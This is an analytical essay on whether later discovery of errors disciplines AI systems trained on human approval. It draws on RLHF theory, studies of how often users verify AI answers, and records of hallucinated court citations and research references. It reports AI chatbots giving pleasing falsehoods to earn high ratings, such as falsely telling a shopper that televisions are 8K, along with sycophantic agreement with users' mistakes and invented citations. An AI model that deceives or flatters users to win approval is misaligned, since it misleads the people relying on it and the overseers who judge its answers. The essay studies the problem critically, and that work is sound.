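# Whether later discovery of errors disciplines AI systems trained for human approval

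## What is the claim that errors will be found out and punished?

Companies train AI chatbots partly on human approval. People judge the answers, and training makes answers like the ones they favoured more common. But people sometimes favour a false answer. Suppose a shopper asks a store's chatbot for a television with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture format, and none of the three sets on offer has it. The chatbot says that two do. The pleased shopper gives the conversation a high rating and buys one of the two. The television arrives some days later and is not 8K. This example comes from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which a language model learned to behave this way from ratings that simulated shoppers gave at the end of each conversation.

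A common response is that this problem will correct itself. The shopper now knows the answer was wrong and will trust the chatbot less. Other shoppers will have the same experience, and developers whose models keep misleading people will lose business to developers whose models don't. If so, false answers will hurt the developer in the long run, even if they get high ratings at first. The argument depends on *later discovery*, which means that someone learns an answer was wrong after rating it or relying on it.

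### How a pleasing answer earns a reward

The usual way to train on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means training a model to produce answers that people, or a second model fitted to people's judgements, rate highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the standard procedure. People first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a program that gives every answer a score $r$, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will pick. In the most widely used version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the chance that people prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ is

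$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}.$$

Finally, developers train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for differing too much from the model they started with.

A preference between two answers is one kind of *approval signal*, meaning any measure of whether a person liked an answer, including a thumbs-up or a mark out of five. No step in the procedure checks the answer against the television itself, so truth affects the score only to the extent that raters recognise it and prefer it.

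People may fail to recognise an error when they rate an answer. In the television case, only the chatbot has the table of product features, so the shopper's rating is a forecast of how the purchase will turn out. Liang and colleagues point out that the chatbot's answer shapes that forecast. An exaggeration raises the shopper's expectations, which raises the rating.

Raters may also prefer agreement to correction even when they could check the facts. Researchers call the resulting fault *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to affirm a user's false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may find the agreeing answer kinder or more supportive, or may simply share the user's mistake. To measure how far reward models reflect such preferences, they added a user's wrong guess to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the guess and 64 that corrected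 it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

That is a large minority. On most of the questions, the correction scored higher even though nobody had to experience the consequences of a mistake. People often approve of the true answer, and the argument about later discovery concerns the cases where they do not.

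In those cases training magnifies the raters' preference. In the idealised mathematics of RLHF, the trained model gives answer $y$ with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the starting model's probability of giving that answer and $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes towards reward. Take a prompt with only two possible answers, one pleasing and false, the other true, and a starting model that gives them equally often. If 60% of raters prefer the pleasing answer, the trained model gives it 60% of the time at $\beta=1$, 88% at $\beta=5$ and 98% at $\beta=10$. A mild preference among raters has become a settled habit of the model. The starting point matters too: a model that almost never gives the false answer to begin with leaves training little to amplify.

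Approval is also only part of what developers reward. For code and mathematics, they can often reward an answer for passing a test or satisfying a proof checker, whether or not a rater likes it. The problem arises with advice, explanation and recommendation, where no such checker is available and developers rely on approval signals. An *approval-trained system* is a model whose training rewards such signals to a substantial degree.

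### The argument that honesty pays

The reply can hold even if people miss most errors. Suppose a false answer gains the developer an amount $g$ in goodwill, people discover it with probability $p$, and each discovery costs the developer $L$ in lost business. Honesty is then the better policy whenever $pL$ is greater than $g$. A cancelled contract costs a company far more than one good rating gains it, so a small chance of discovery might be enough. People also use chatbots repeatedly, which gives them many chances to notice errors, and they can tell each other about the ones they find.

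Several people have defended versions of this claim. One is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and a founder of "effective accelerationism", a movement to speed up AI progress. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he argues that whoever deploys an AI system is or should be liable for what it does, so businesses will not buy unreliable systems and the market will favour AI that does what people want. He also expects independent auditing firms to appear, since customers will need some way of knowing which products to trust. When Fridman objected that markets often lack perfect information and that bad actors manipulate them, Verdon answered that this is why free speech and free information matter. He thereby concedes that the market can favour reliable AI only if information about reliability gets out.

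Marginal Revolution's *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023) quotes the economist Robin Hanson as expecting law and competition to push AI suppliers to give customers more of what they want. Hanson similarly concedes that competition sometimes causes firms to cheat customers in ways the customers cannot see, but calls such cases rare. That may well be right for most products, but it is less obviously right for a product trained on customers' impressions of it, because such training selects for whatever improves those impressions, including things customers cannot see.

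Developers also make this argument about themselves. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says its goals match its users' goals because people whom ChatGPT really helps will want to stay subscribed. The company therefore tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are a better measure than an immediate rating because they leave time for users to discover mistakes. But they don't show whether users have discovered them, since someone who never learns that an answer was wrong is as likely to return as someone who got a correct one.

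There is some evidence that business buyers care about more than whether a model is pleasant to talk to. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says that putting safety first has reassured corporate customers that its models are less risky than competitors' (Fortune, 2026). Kahn, in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, likewise writes that the emphasis on safety is helping the company win over big business. Amodei has an obvious interest in making this claim, and a general reputation for safety is not the same as a record of true answers. A company can choose a supplier for its reputation without having caught a rival's model in an error. Still, buyers who pay for reassurance probably also care about being misled.

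In the most ambitious version of the claim, the pressure comes from more than customers. In March 2023, the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Want to win the AGI race?* that society cares a great deal about safety, and that a company's ability to align its AI, meaning to make it reliably do what people intend, could decide whether the company gets to deploy it at all. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Aschenbrenner doubts that any firm could spread a model across the whole economy without being able to ensure that it obeys the law. He expects press attention, employees, boards and governments to make alignment problems impossible to ignore, which would make solving them worth a lot of money. The post's examples are about large dangers more than false product descriptions.

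A reader objected in the comments that commercial incentives push companies to make systems that *appear* to do what users want, rather than systems that actually do it. The commenter expected those incentives to be strong enough to prevent public embarrassments, such as the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot early in 2023, but too weak to make companies fund research on models that deceive. Another reader defended Aschenbrenner, arguing that the post relies on governments, the media and industry standards as well as on consumers, and that these could use tests that are harder to fool than an ordinary customer.

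The answer depends on who discovers the errors. A good appearance may be enough to satisfy a shopper, but not a regulator or an auditor with better instruments. Aschenbrenner's own post says, in a passage on AI that surpasses human ability, that people cannot prevent bad behaviour they cannot detect. The post treats this as a technical problem that money will help to solve. But the money is supposed to come from people who object to the bad behaviour, and they have to detect it before they can object.

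### Two routes from a discovered error to a better model

Discovery could improve a model in two ways, which defenders of the reply tend to conflate. On the *market route*, users and buyers leave or threaten to leave, the developer loses money or expects to, and its staff change the product in response. This can happen without anyone rating an answer. On the *training route*, the discovered error changes the reward, even if no customer leaves. A user goes back and marks the answer down, or a rater who has learned the truth picks the other answer, and the next round of training makes the false answer less common.

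Either form of discipline can work while the other fails. A company might lose customers over false answers without knowing which answers drove them away, so its reward model keeps scoring those answers highly. Or it might collect excellent corrections from a handful of users without any drop in sales.

According to OpenAI, an update in early 2025 made ChatGPT too agreeable, so that it sometimes said what sounded nice instead of what would help. OpenAI withdrew the update, changed how it uses feedback and began work on better measures of long-term usefulness. The error was found and corrected, roughly as defenders of the claim say it should be. But this is a favourable case for them, because excessive agreeableness shows up across many conversations, while a false claim about a particular television would show up only for the person who bought it.

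The arithmetic of RLHF gives the training route some support. In the earlier example of a prompt with two answers, 60% of raters who do not know the truth prefer the pleasing one. If raters who have found out the truth always prefer the true answer, the pleasing answer loses its majority once informed raters supply more than one in six of the comparisons. The true answer then scores higher, and the training that spread the falsehood starts to remove it. If 80% of uninformed raters prefer the pleasing answer, the informed share has to pass three in eight. Shapira and colleagues also show that a few comparisons in which raters overwhelmingly reject agreement can outweigh many mild preferences for it. That result holds when training optimizes weakly for the score. Under strong optimization, the few highest-scoring answers matter most, and they may include a flattering falsehood that nobody has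 caught.

Both routes depend on a chain of five conditions, which the questions that follow take in turn.

| Condition | On the market route | On the training route |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the error | The shopper sees that the set is not 8K | The shopper, or a paid rater, learns that the set is not 8K |
| They trace it to the AI | The shopper blames the chatbot's advice | Someone connects the fault with a particular answer |
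| They act on it or report it | The shopper stops using the chatbot, or warns others | The shopper reports the error or changes the rating |
| The news reaches someone with power over the model | Whoever pays for the chatbot feels the loss and presses the developer | The report enters the data from which the developer sets the reward |
| Behaviour changes in the intended direction | The developer makes the answers truer | Training makes false claims rarer, and not merely harder to catch |

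The first condition, that the user discovers the error, is easy to meet with the television because the set arrives and the shopper can read its label. Someone given bad advice about a pension or a medicine may never find out so clearly. The second condition, that the user traces the error to the assistant, is harder to meet even for the shopper, who could just as well suspect the manufacturer, the warehouse or a faulty memory of the conversation. By the time the third condition matters, the shopper has long since closed the chat and given a high rating, and correcting that rating takes effort and won't get them a refund.

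The fourth condition has a further complication on the market route because the chatbot's customer is the store, not the shopper. The store loses money if the shopper returns the television and makes money if the shopper keeps it anyway.

An error goes unpunished if any one condition fails, and modest losses at each condition compound quickly. If half of the remaining errors met each of the first four conditions, about 6% would reach the people who set the reward, well short of the one in six required in the two-answer example. The 50% rate is hypothetical, and real rates surely vary across uses of AI. The market route can also work with fewer discoveries if each is expensive enough, such as one that leads to a lost corporate contract.

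## How often do people check what an AI tells them?

The shopper in the television example could have caught the error before paying by looking up the set on the manufacturer's website. This is *verification*, which means checking an answer against something other than the answer before relying on it, such as by opening a source, running a search, redoing a sum or asking someone who knows. If most people did this most of the time, few pleasing falsehoods would go unnoticed. People discover some errors just by using the answer, as when code fails to run, but they will find many others only if they deliberately check.

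Records of what people do in ordinary life, such as browsing records, are the best evidence of how often they check what an AI tells them. Experiments are more artificial, but the researchers know which answers were wrong, which browsing records rarely show. Surveys are weaker evidence because people misremember their habits and like to seem careful.

### Browsing records

Since 2024, Google has placed "AI Overviews", short AI-written summaries, at the top of many results pages. The summaries link to their sources, so readers can check them with a click. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyses the browsing of 900 US adults who let an app record it throughout March 2025. They made 68,879 different searches, and 18% of these produced a summary. Most of the summaries (88%) cited three or more sources. People clicked on a cited source in 1% of their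 visits to pages with a summary.

People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google's results page had an AI summary and 15% when it didn't. They were also more likely to stop browsing altogether after a page with a summary (26% against 16%). These gaps might reflect the kind of question, since Google shows summaries more often for long queries and for those phrased as questions. But both gaps remained when Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, adjusted for the length and wording of the query and for each person's habits. They make no causal claim, because nobody had assigned the summaries at random.

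In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) randomly assigned whether people saw AI Overviews. They recruited 1,065 US users, who installed a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For one group, the extension removed every overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. On searches where Google would have shown an overview, people made 0.61 clicks to outside websites per search when it was hidden and 0.38 when it was shown. The overviews raised the share of searches without any outside click from 54% to 72%. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups behaved alike, as one would expect if the overviews caused the difference.

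Almost all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page. When an overview appeared lower down, people clicked as often as they did without one. People were equally satisfied with their searches whether or not they saw overviews, so a satisfaction rating would not have shown that they consulted fewer sources.

People who click less when they see an AI summary are not necessarily checking less, because before summaries they mostly clicked to get an answer, not to test one they already had. But someone who opens two or three pages may notice that they disagree without having set out to check anything, and summaries make that less likely. In a later summary of the experiment, Agarwal and Sen report that visitors stayed on outside sites for about as long with overviews as without them, which gives no sign that the people who still click read the source more closely.

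The measured click rate also depends heavily on how researchers measure it. In Agarwal and Sen's data, 28% of searches with an overview led to at least one outside click, about three times the rate in Pew's. This may be partly because Agarwal and Sen logged the clicks themselves, while Pew compared the next address a person visited with the links on a results page it had collected in April, weeks after the search. Neither method captures offline checks, such as a phone call to a pharmacist. The 1% figure therefore measures how often people open the cited source straight away, and some of those who don't will check in another way.

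Conversations with chatbots are harder to study because companies keep the records. Anthropic (2026) used its own models to classify 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude, each with several exchanges, from one week in January 2026. Claude produced something like a document, a program or an interactive tool in about one in eight of them. Users gave more detailed instructions in these conversations but were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

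The drop is more striking because users also revised the work more often in these conversations, and across the whole sample, users questioned the AI much more in conversations where they revised its work. Anthropic suggests that a polished product may seem to need no more scrutiny. It also notes that users may have tested the product elsewhere, by running the program or showing the draft to a colleague. That seems likely for code but less likely for a report full of figures.

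### Experiments with known errors

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied checking under conditions that made it easy. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. For every participant, three of the six answers were wrong. A button next to the chatbot opened a Google search for the question, and a browser extension recorded the pages people visited.

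On any one question, about 55% of participants opened a website that was not another AI tool. Most participants did so either every time or never. Eighty-two opened such a site for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for only some. Differences between people explained a great deal of the variation in checking, while differences between questions explained almost none.

The rate is far above anything in the browsing records, and it may well overstate how often people ordinarily check. The search button encouraged people to check. Most of those invited dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed may have been unusually conscientious. The researchers also excluded anyone who had agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes, because they judged that these people weren't making an effort. That is a reasonable way to collect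 good data, but it may have removed the people who accept whatever an AI tells them.

Checking doesn't guarantee that someone will find the error, either. When the chatbot was wrong, participants who visited more ordinary websites were not significantly more likely to choose the right answer. Yazan and colleagues had deliberately picked questions on which online sources conflict. One asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The answer is a tigress that lived in Nepal and northern India in the late nineteenth century, but the chatbot said a mosquito, and many web pages call mosquitoes the deadliest animals. A question about a television's resolution would probably be much quicker to settle by searching. But in five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024), which Yazan and colleagues cite, searching online about false news stories made people *more* likely to believe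 them.

In some tasks, people can check an answer by reasoning alone. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but quick arithmetic shows it costs 5. Participants could open a chat with an AI assistant. On some randomly chosen puzzles, the researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to give the tempting wrong answer with confidence.

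In the first of Shaw and Nave's three experiments, which had 359 participants, people with access to an AI assistant opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they opened it and the assistant was wrong, they followed its advice 79.8% of the time. People without access solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71.0% when the assistant was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, so many of them accepted errors they would have avoided on their own. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

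The data may not fully support the label. People who followed wrong advice may still have examined it, because these puzzles are designed to fool even people who think about them, and more than half of the unaided answers were also wrong. The fall in accuracy is better evidence, since the puzzles were equally difficult with and without the assistant.

### Whether checks fall on the wrong answers

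In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people were no more likely to open another source when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. This held both for ordinary websites and for other AI tools. Rare checking would matter less if people checked mainly the answers that were wrong, because someone who verified only one answer in twenty could still catch most errors.

People were more likely to visit ordinary websites on questions they thought were difficult for the chatbot, but they rated the difficulty after they had answered, so the checking may have produced the rating. Someone who had looked up the question and found the chatbot contradicted would naturally conclude that the question was hard for it. The same ambiguity affects the finding that people who trusted chatbots less checked more, since the researchers measured trust at the end of the experiment. Even if perceived difficulty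 did prompt the checking, it was a poor guide to the chatbot's errors. Participants who thought a question hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject both wrong and right answers.

Shaw and Nave found somewhat better judgement in a test where people could work out the solution for themselves. People who had opened the chat were nearly three times as likely to reject the assistant's answer when it was wrong (20.2%) as when it was right (7.3%).

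Rejections are much less useful as evidence of error when errors are rare. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers and 50 of them are wrong. At the rates in this experiment, people would reject about 10 of the wrong answers and 69 of the right ones. Roughly seven out of eight rejections would be mistaken, so a developer who treated a rejection as evidence of an error would usually be misled. The true rates would surely differ for an assistant that was right 95% of the time, because people would have less reason to be suspicious. But people would have to reject far fewer correct answers before their rejections became a reliable sign of error.

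### Tone and confidence

People have to decide what to check using clues in the answer and their own sense of certainty, neither of which is very informative. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to AI raised participants' confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Those who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after every puzzle. Those who felt surer were more often right overall, but confidence was about the same whether the assistant was right or wrong.

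A chatbot's warmth can make people more likely to accept its errors. As part of their experiment, Yazan and colleagues gave one group a neutral chatbot and the other the same answers rewritten with emojis, an enthusiastic opening ("Amazing question!") and a friendly offer to keep talking. The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot.

Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth had a statistically significant effect only when the answer was wrong, but the estimate for correct answers was almost the same size and narrowly missed significance. The simplest reading is that a warm manner makes people more inclined to agree in general. Warmth also did not significantly reduce the number of correct choices when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had four options, so some of the people who went along with the warm chatbot might otherwise have picked a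 different wrong answer. The finding rests on one experiment with six questions and needs repeating.

The chatbot's warmth did not significantly change how often people checked other sources, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference. Yazan and colleagues think warmth matters later, when someone has found conflicting sources and has to choose between them. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when explaining how they had decided, and four said it counted against the chatbot. If Yazan and colleagues are right, a friendly tone could make people more likely to believe a false answer even after checking it. Training for approval would tend to encourage such a tone wherever raters like it.

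### Why surveys disagree with the records

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 4% of all survey respondents across 27 countries and territories said they always or often clicked through from AI chatbots to original news sources. Only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news at all, which suggests that very roughly four in ten of those users say they always or often click through. Because both percentages are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from about 37% to 53%.

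That is far more than the 1% of visits in which Pew's panel clicked on a cited source, but both figures could be accurate because Pew counted visits while the Reuters Institute counted people. Someone who opens a source a few times a week may describe that as "often" while leaving dozens of other answers unchecked. The surveys and the records also cover different products and people. Pew recorded all kinds of Google searches, including trivial ones, while the Reuters Institute asked about news, and its chatbot users were disproportionately people who follow the news closely. Those people may well care more about where a story came from.

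Clicks are also an uncertain measure of how often people check. Among chatbot users who said they clicked through, 51% said they wanted more detail. Those who clicked through were also more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify the news or learn about its source. A third of chatbot users across 45 countries and territories said they had asked a chatbot to assess how reliable a news source was, which a count of clicks would miss.

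A survey could report that few people check AI answers or that most do, depending on small changes in the wording of the question. Someone who looks up anything an AI says about medicines or contracts but never checks a recipe would say no if asked whether they *always* verify AI answers, but yes if asked whether they verify them *when it matters*. A log of their browsing would show them accepting nearly everything.

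People may also describe their own checking inaccurately. At the end of their experiment, Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, and 115 of the 199 described checking under certain conditions. But only 54 participants had visited ordinary websites for some questions and not others, so at least 61 of the 115 had visited them for every question or for none. Some may have varied their use of other AI tools instead, or applied a condition that all six questions met. Others probably overestimated how selective they were.

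### High stakes and careful minorities

Averages over all searches may make users look more careless than they are. There is little reason to check a café's opening hours, so someone who saved their effort for important questions would seem to check very little in most browsing records. Shaw and Nave found that people respond to incentives. In their third experiment, with 450 participants, one group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. Among those who used the chat, the share of wrong answers that people rejected rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. They also accepted slightly more of the correct answers, so they had become more discerning rather than just more suspicious.

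This is the best evidence that people can check selectively when they have a reason to. But the participants received money and feedback together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of caring about the answer from the effect of seeing their mistakes straight away. In ordinary life, important questions often come without such feedback. Even with both the money and the feedback, participants who used the chat accepted most of the wrong answers.

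Evidence on serious subjects is thinner. Yazan and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which people answered medical questions and could consult other sources. Those with access to an AI checked less than those without it and got fewer answers right. But this was a study, and participants might have taken more care over their own symptoms. Chapekis and colleagues cite an audit by Desheng Hu and colleagues (2025), who found AI Overviews on 84% of results pages for searches about baby care and pregnancy, often without medical warnings. People do see AI answers on subjects where mistakes could be dangerous, but the audit did not track what parents did after reading them.

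A small number of careful people might also protect everyone else. Suppose that each person who sees a particular false answer has a probability $q$ of checking it, finding the error and reporting it. If $n$ people see the answer and act independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With $q$ at 1%, the chance is 63% after 100 people have seen the answer and over 99% after 500. Even if some people check habitually and others never do, the error can still be caught as long as some of the checkers see it. For example, if a popular chatbot keeps giving the same false date for a famous battle, a historian will soon see it.

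The formula holds only if checkers succeed or fail independently of one another. If the chatbot took its mistake from a popular website, many checkers will consult that website and wrongly conclude that the answer is correct. A single report also has little effect unless the developer gives it special attention, because one rating among 500 would hardly change a reward model's scores. A careful minority can therefore have more influence through a newspaper story or a complaint that an employee reads than through ratings.

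No stranger's diligence will help, either, when only one person sees the error, as with advice based on someone's own pension records.

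## Which wrong answers come to light without anyone checking?

Someone who never checks answers will still find out that some were wrong, such as when a program crashes, a jam recipe produces syrup, or a new television's label lists a different resolution from the one the AI gave. Other errors leave no such sign, and the user may never discover them.

Economists draw a similar distinction among ordinary purchases. In 1970, Phillip Nelson separated *search goods*, whose quality a buyer can judge before paying, such as a jacket that can be tried on, from *experience goods*, whose quality becomes clear only in use, such as a restaurant meal. Three years later, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added *credence goods*, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix, since the patient cannot tell afterwards whether it needed to come out.

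Users can judge some AI answers immediately and others only after acting on them, and there are some they may never be able to judge. A user who asks for a friendlier version of an email can judge the result by reading it. Someone who asks for directions to a station will learn on the way whether they were right. But someone who asks whether to take a vitamin supplement may take it for years without learning whether it did any good.

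The boundaries between these categories are blurry, and where an answer falls depends on the user. A proof is a search good for a mathematician who can follow it but a credence good for a student who can't. An answer can also be a credence good in practice because checking it would take more effort than the knowledge is worth.

The television is an experience good, so it is a favourable example for anyone who expects errors to be discovered.

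### Proofs and programs

A mathematical proof has all its evidence on the page, so readers can find a mistake without waiting for its consequences. If the proof is written in a suitable formal language, a computer can check every step. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts presenting an internal model's reported progress on 372 problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them within a day because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used.

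The first error surfaced in a day, probably partly because mathematicians care whether someone has really solved an open problem. A subtler error could take longer to surface, and a wrong step in a student's private homework help may never reach anyone able to spot it.

Faulty code often fails visibly because it won't run or doesn't pass a test that programmers wrote in advance. But it can run for months before it receives an input it handles wrongly, such as a birth date of 29 February.

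*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of *pull requests* they produced. These are proposed changes to the code that colleagues can review before accepting. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Yet the share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly.

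This is what one would expect if the AI's code was sound. But people were also looking at the code less. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a person's written comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work. He and his colleagues reason that if lax review had let more defective code through, reverts and follow-up fixes should have risen, so they take the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

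But someone has to notice a fault before they can revert it. Suppose a fraction $f$ of changes contain a fault, and developers find and revert a fraction $d$ of those faults during the study. Reverts then amount to roughly

$$f \times d$$

of all changes. If faults became 50% more common while developers caught a third fewer of them, the revert share would stay exactly the same. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts are a short-term measure that misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

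The increase in bug fixes in the same study is just as ambiguous. Bug fixes per developer grew about 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests overall. Developers may have been using AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or repairing new ones that AI had introduced. The researchers couldn't tell which without the company's bug records.

Other organisations were also reviewing less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that across 224 organisations, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of the rate in early 2024. Comments on code written without AI also fell, to 46% of that rate.

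### Courts

In court, opposing lawyers have a motive to find mistakes. Exposing a precedent that doesn't exist helps their case, and looking it up takes a minute. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions, records ten invented cases.

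Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, generally includes a decision in his database only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI invented. In an entry from May 2026, he describes an Indian insolvency case in which a tribunal's own order allegedly cited invented precedents. Counsel for the company's suspended director said that only two of the judgments the tribunal cited could be verified, and the Supreme Court asked for a list.

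Opposing lawyers don't always check citations, though. An ABA Journal article from June 2026, which Currier quotes on an ethics blog, reports that courts have admonished lawyers for failing to spot fake citations in the other side's filings. In at least two cases, judges refused to award fees or grant relief to lawyers who hadn't pointed the errors out.

Opponents also have a motive to expose an error only when doing so helps their case. Hicks notes that AI's legal mistakes include arguments that subtly hurt the client. An opponent who notices one has good reason to say nothing, and the client who loses may blame the judge or the facts. *Mata* and cases like it may therefore make adversaries seem better at finding mistakes than they are. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) ranks fabricated citations as the most common type of known incident, ahead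 of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. They may well be the most common error, but they could also rank first because they are the easiest to prove.

The number of known cases rose sharply after the first sanctions. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries in the database that involved a lawyer and found 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to mid-October. The early sanctions did not stop the practice, but we can't tell from these figures whether they deterred anyone, because many more lawyers were using AI by then.

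Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a worldwide total of 712 decisions at the end of December 2025. By 23 November 2026 the total had reached 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). But the number of new cases per quarter has begun to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 a little more than halfway through the fourth quarter, and attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

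That explanation is plausible. Hicks cites a survey in which the share of law firms' summer associates who used AI at work rose from 80% to 96% in a year, so falling use is an unlikely cause. Lawyers can also now find fake citations with free or automated checking tools, which should have made each one more likely to be discovered. But the recent figures may be incomplete. The four quarterly counts and the 712 earlier decisions add up to only 2,102, which suggests Charlotin keeps finding older cases, and this year's counts could rise too.

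British experience has been less encouraging. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) listed 100 confirmed or suspected incidents by late October, up from two or three in February 2025. Lee, a barrister, had expected better technology to solve the problem by now. But a running total can only go up, so this increase doesn't contradict the slowdown in Charlotin's quarterly figures.

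None of these counts gives the rate of undiscovered errors because, as Vaquill points out, nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged. The 2,334 known cases could be most of 3,000 filings with invented material or about 1% of 200,000. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. That may be true, but the database can't establish it.

Even when a court exposes an error, the AI tool's developer may not learn of it. The court penalizes the lawyer, or the person who filed without one. Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving a lawyer, and only 117 of them named the AI tool. In the other four-fifths, the developer cannot tell from the public record that its product was responsible.

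### Research papers

An invented reference in a research paper is almost the same error as an invented precedent in a court filing, and it is just as easy to look up. But a research paper has no opposing counsel with a reason to check it. Its argument usually holds up without the fake reference, and a reader who finds the fake gains little by reporting it.

Because papers are public, researchers can search them for errors that nobody noticed, which is much harder to do with court filings. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and searched for each title in large publication databases, including Google Scholar. Some references had failed to match even before AI chatbots became common, because of misspellings or obscure sources, so the researchers attributed to AI only the rise in the unmatched share above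 that earlier level.

They estimate that the 2025 papers in the four collections they studied contain 146,932 invented references. By August 2025, the share of invented references ranged from 0.21% on bioRxiv, a site for biology *preprints* (papers that authors post before journal review), to 1.91% on a site for social science papers. The invented references were spread thinly over many papers, so rejecting the few worst papers would not remove most of them.

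Most of the invented references got past moderators and journal editors. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those in papers submitted to arXiv, a large preprint site, passed moderation. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with the versions journals published, and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. This second figure may be somewhat too high, because some of the unmatched references may have been real works missing from the databases, which editors had no reason to remove.

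Smaller audits also found invented references that expert reviewers had missed. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports that GPTZero found them in 50 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference. GPTZero sells detection software, so it has an interest in finding such errors, but other researchers have found them too. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that Sakai and colleagues identified nearly 300 published papers with at least one invented reference.

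An invented reference can also become harder to expose over time. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar lists a growing number of works that match no real publication but are already cited in other papers. Someone who looks one up may find it listed and conclude that it exists. Developers also train models on these papers, so future models may learn to treat the invented references as real.

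Zhao and colleagues argue that errors like these are probably easiest to catch in science, and that they are likely to be more common and harder to detect in legal filings, medical records and government reports. This seems right for claims in clinical notes or policy memos, which have no index to check them against. It is less convincing for court citations, because lawyers have searchable case records and the opposing side has a reason to use them. Readers of scientific papers also have excellent means of checking, but most lack a motive to do so.

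### Advice about health, money and personal life

For much of the advice people ask for, means and motive would not be enough, because the person who follows the advice cannot tell what effect it had. Suppose that 80% of people with a certain kind of back pain recover within a month if they do nothing. A chatbot recommends an exercise that slows healing, so only 70% of those who follow its advice recover in that time. Of every 100 people who do the exercise, 30 are still in pain after a month, but 20 of them would have been anyway. None of the 30 can tell whether the exercise is to blame, and the 70 who recovered may well credit the advice even though it did not help them.

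Back pain has many causes, so someone who is still in pain could blame the exercise, an old mattress, a long drive or bad luck. A person who did the exercise also never sees how the month would have gone without it.

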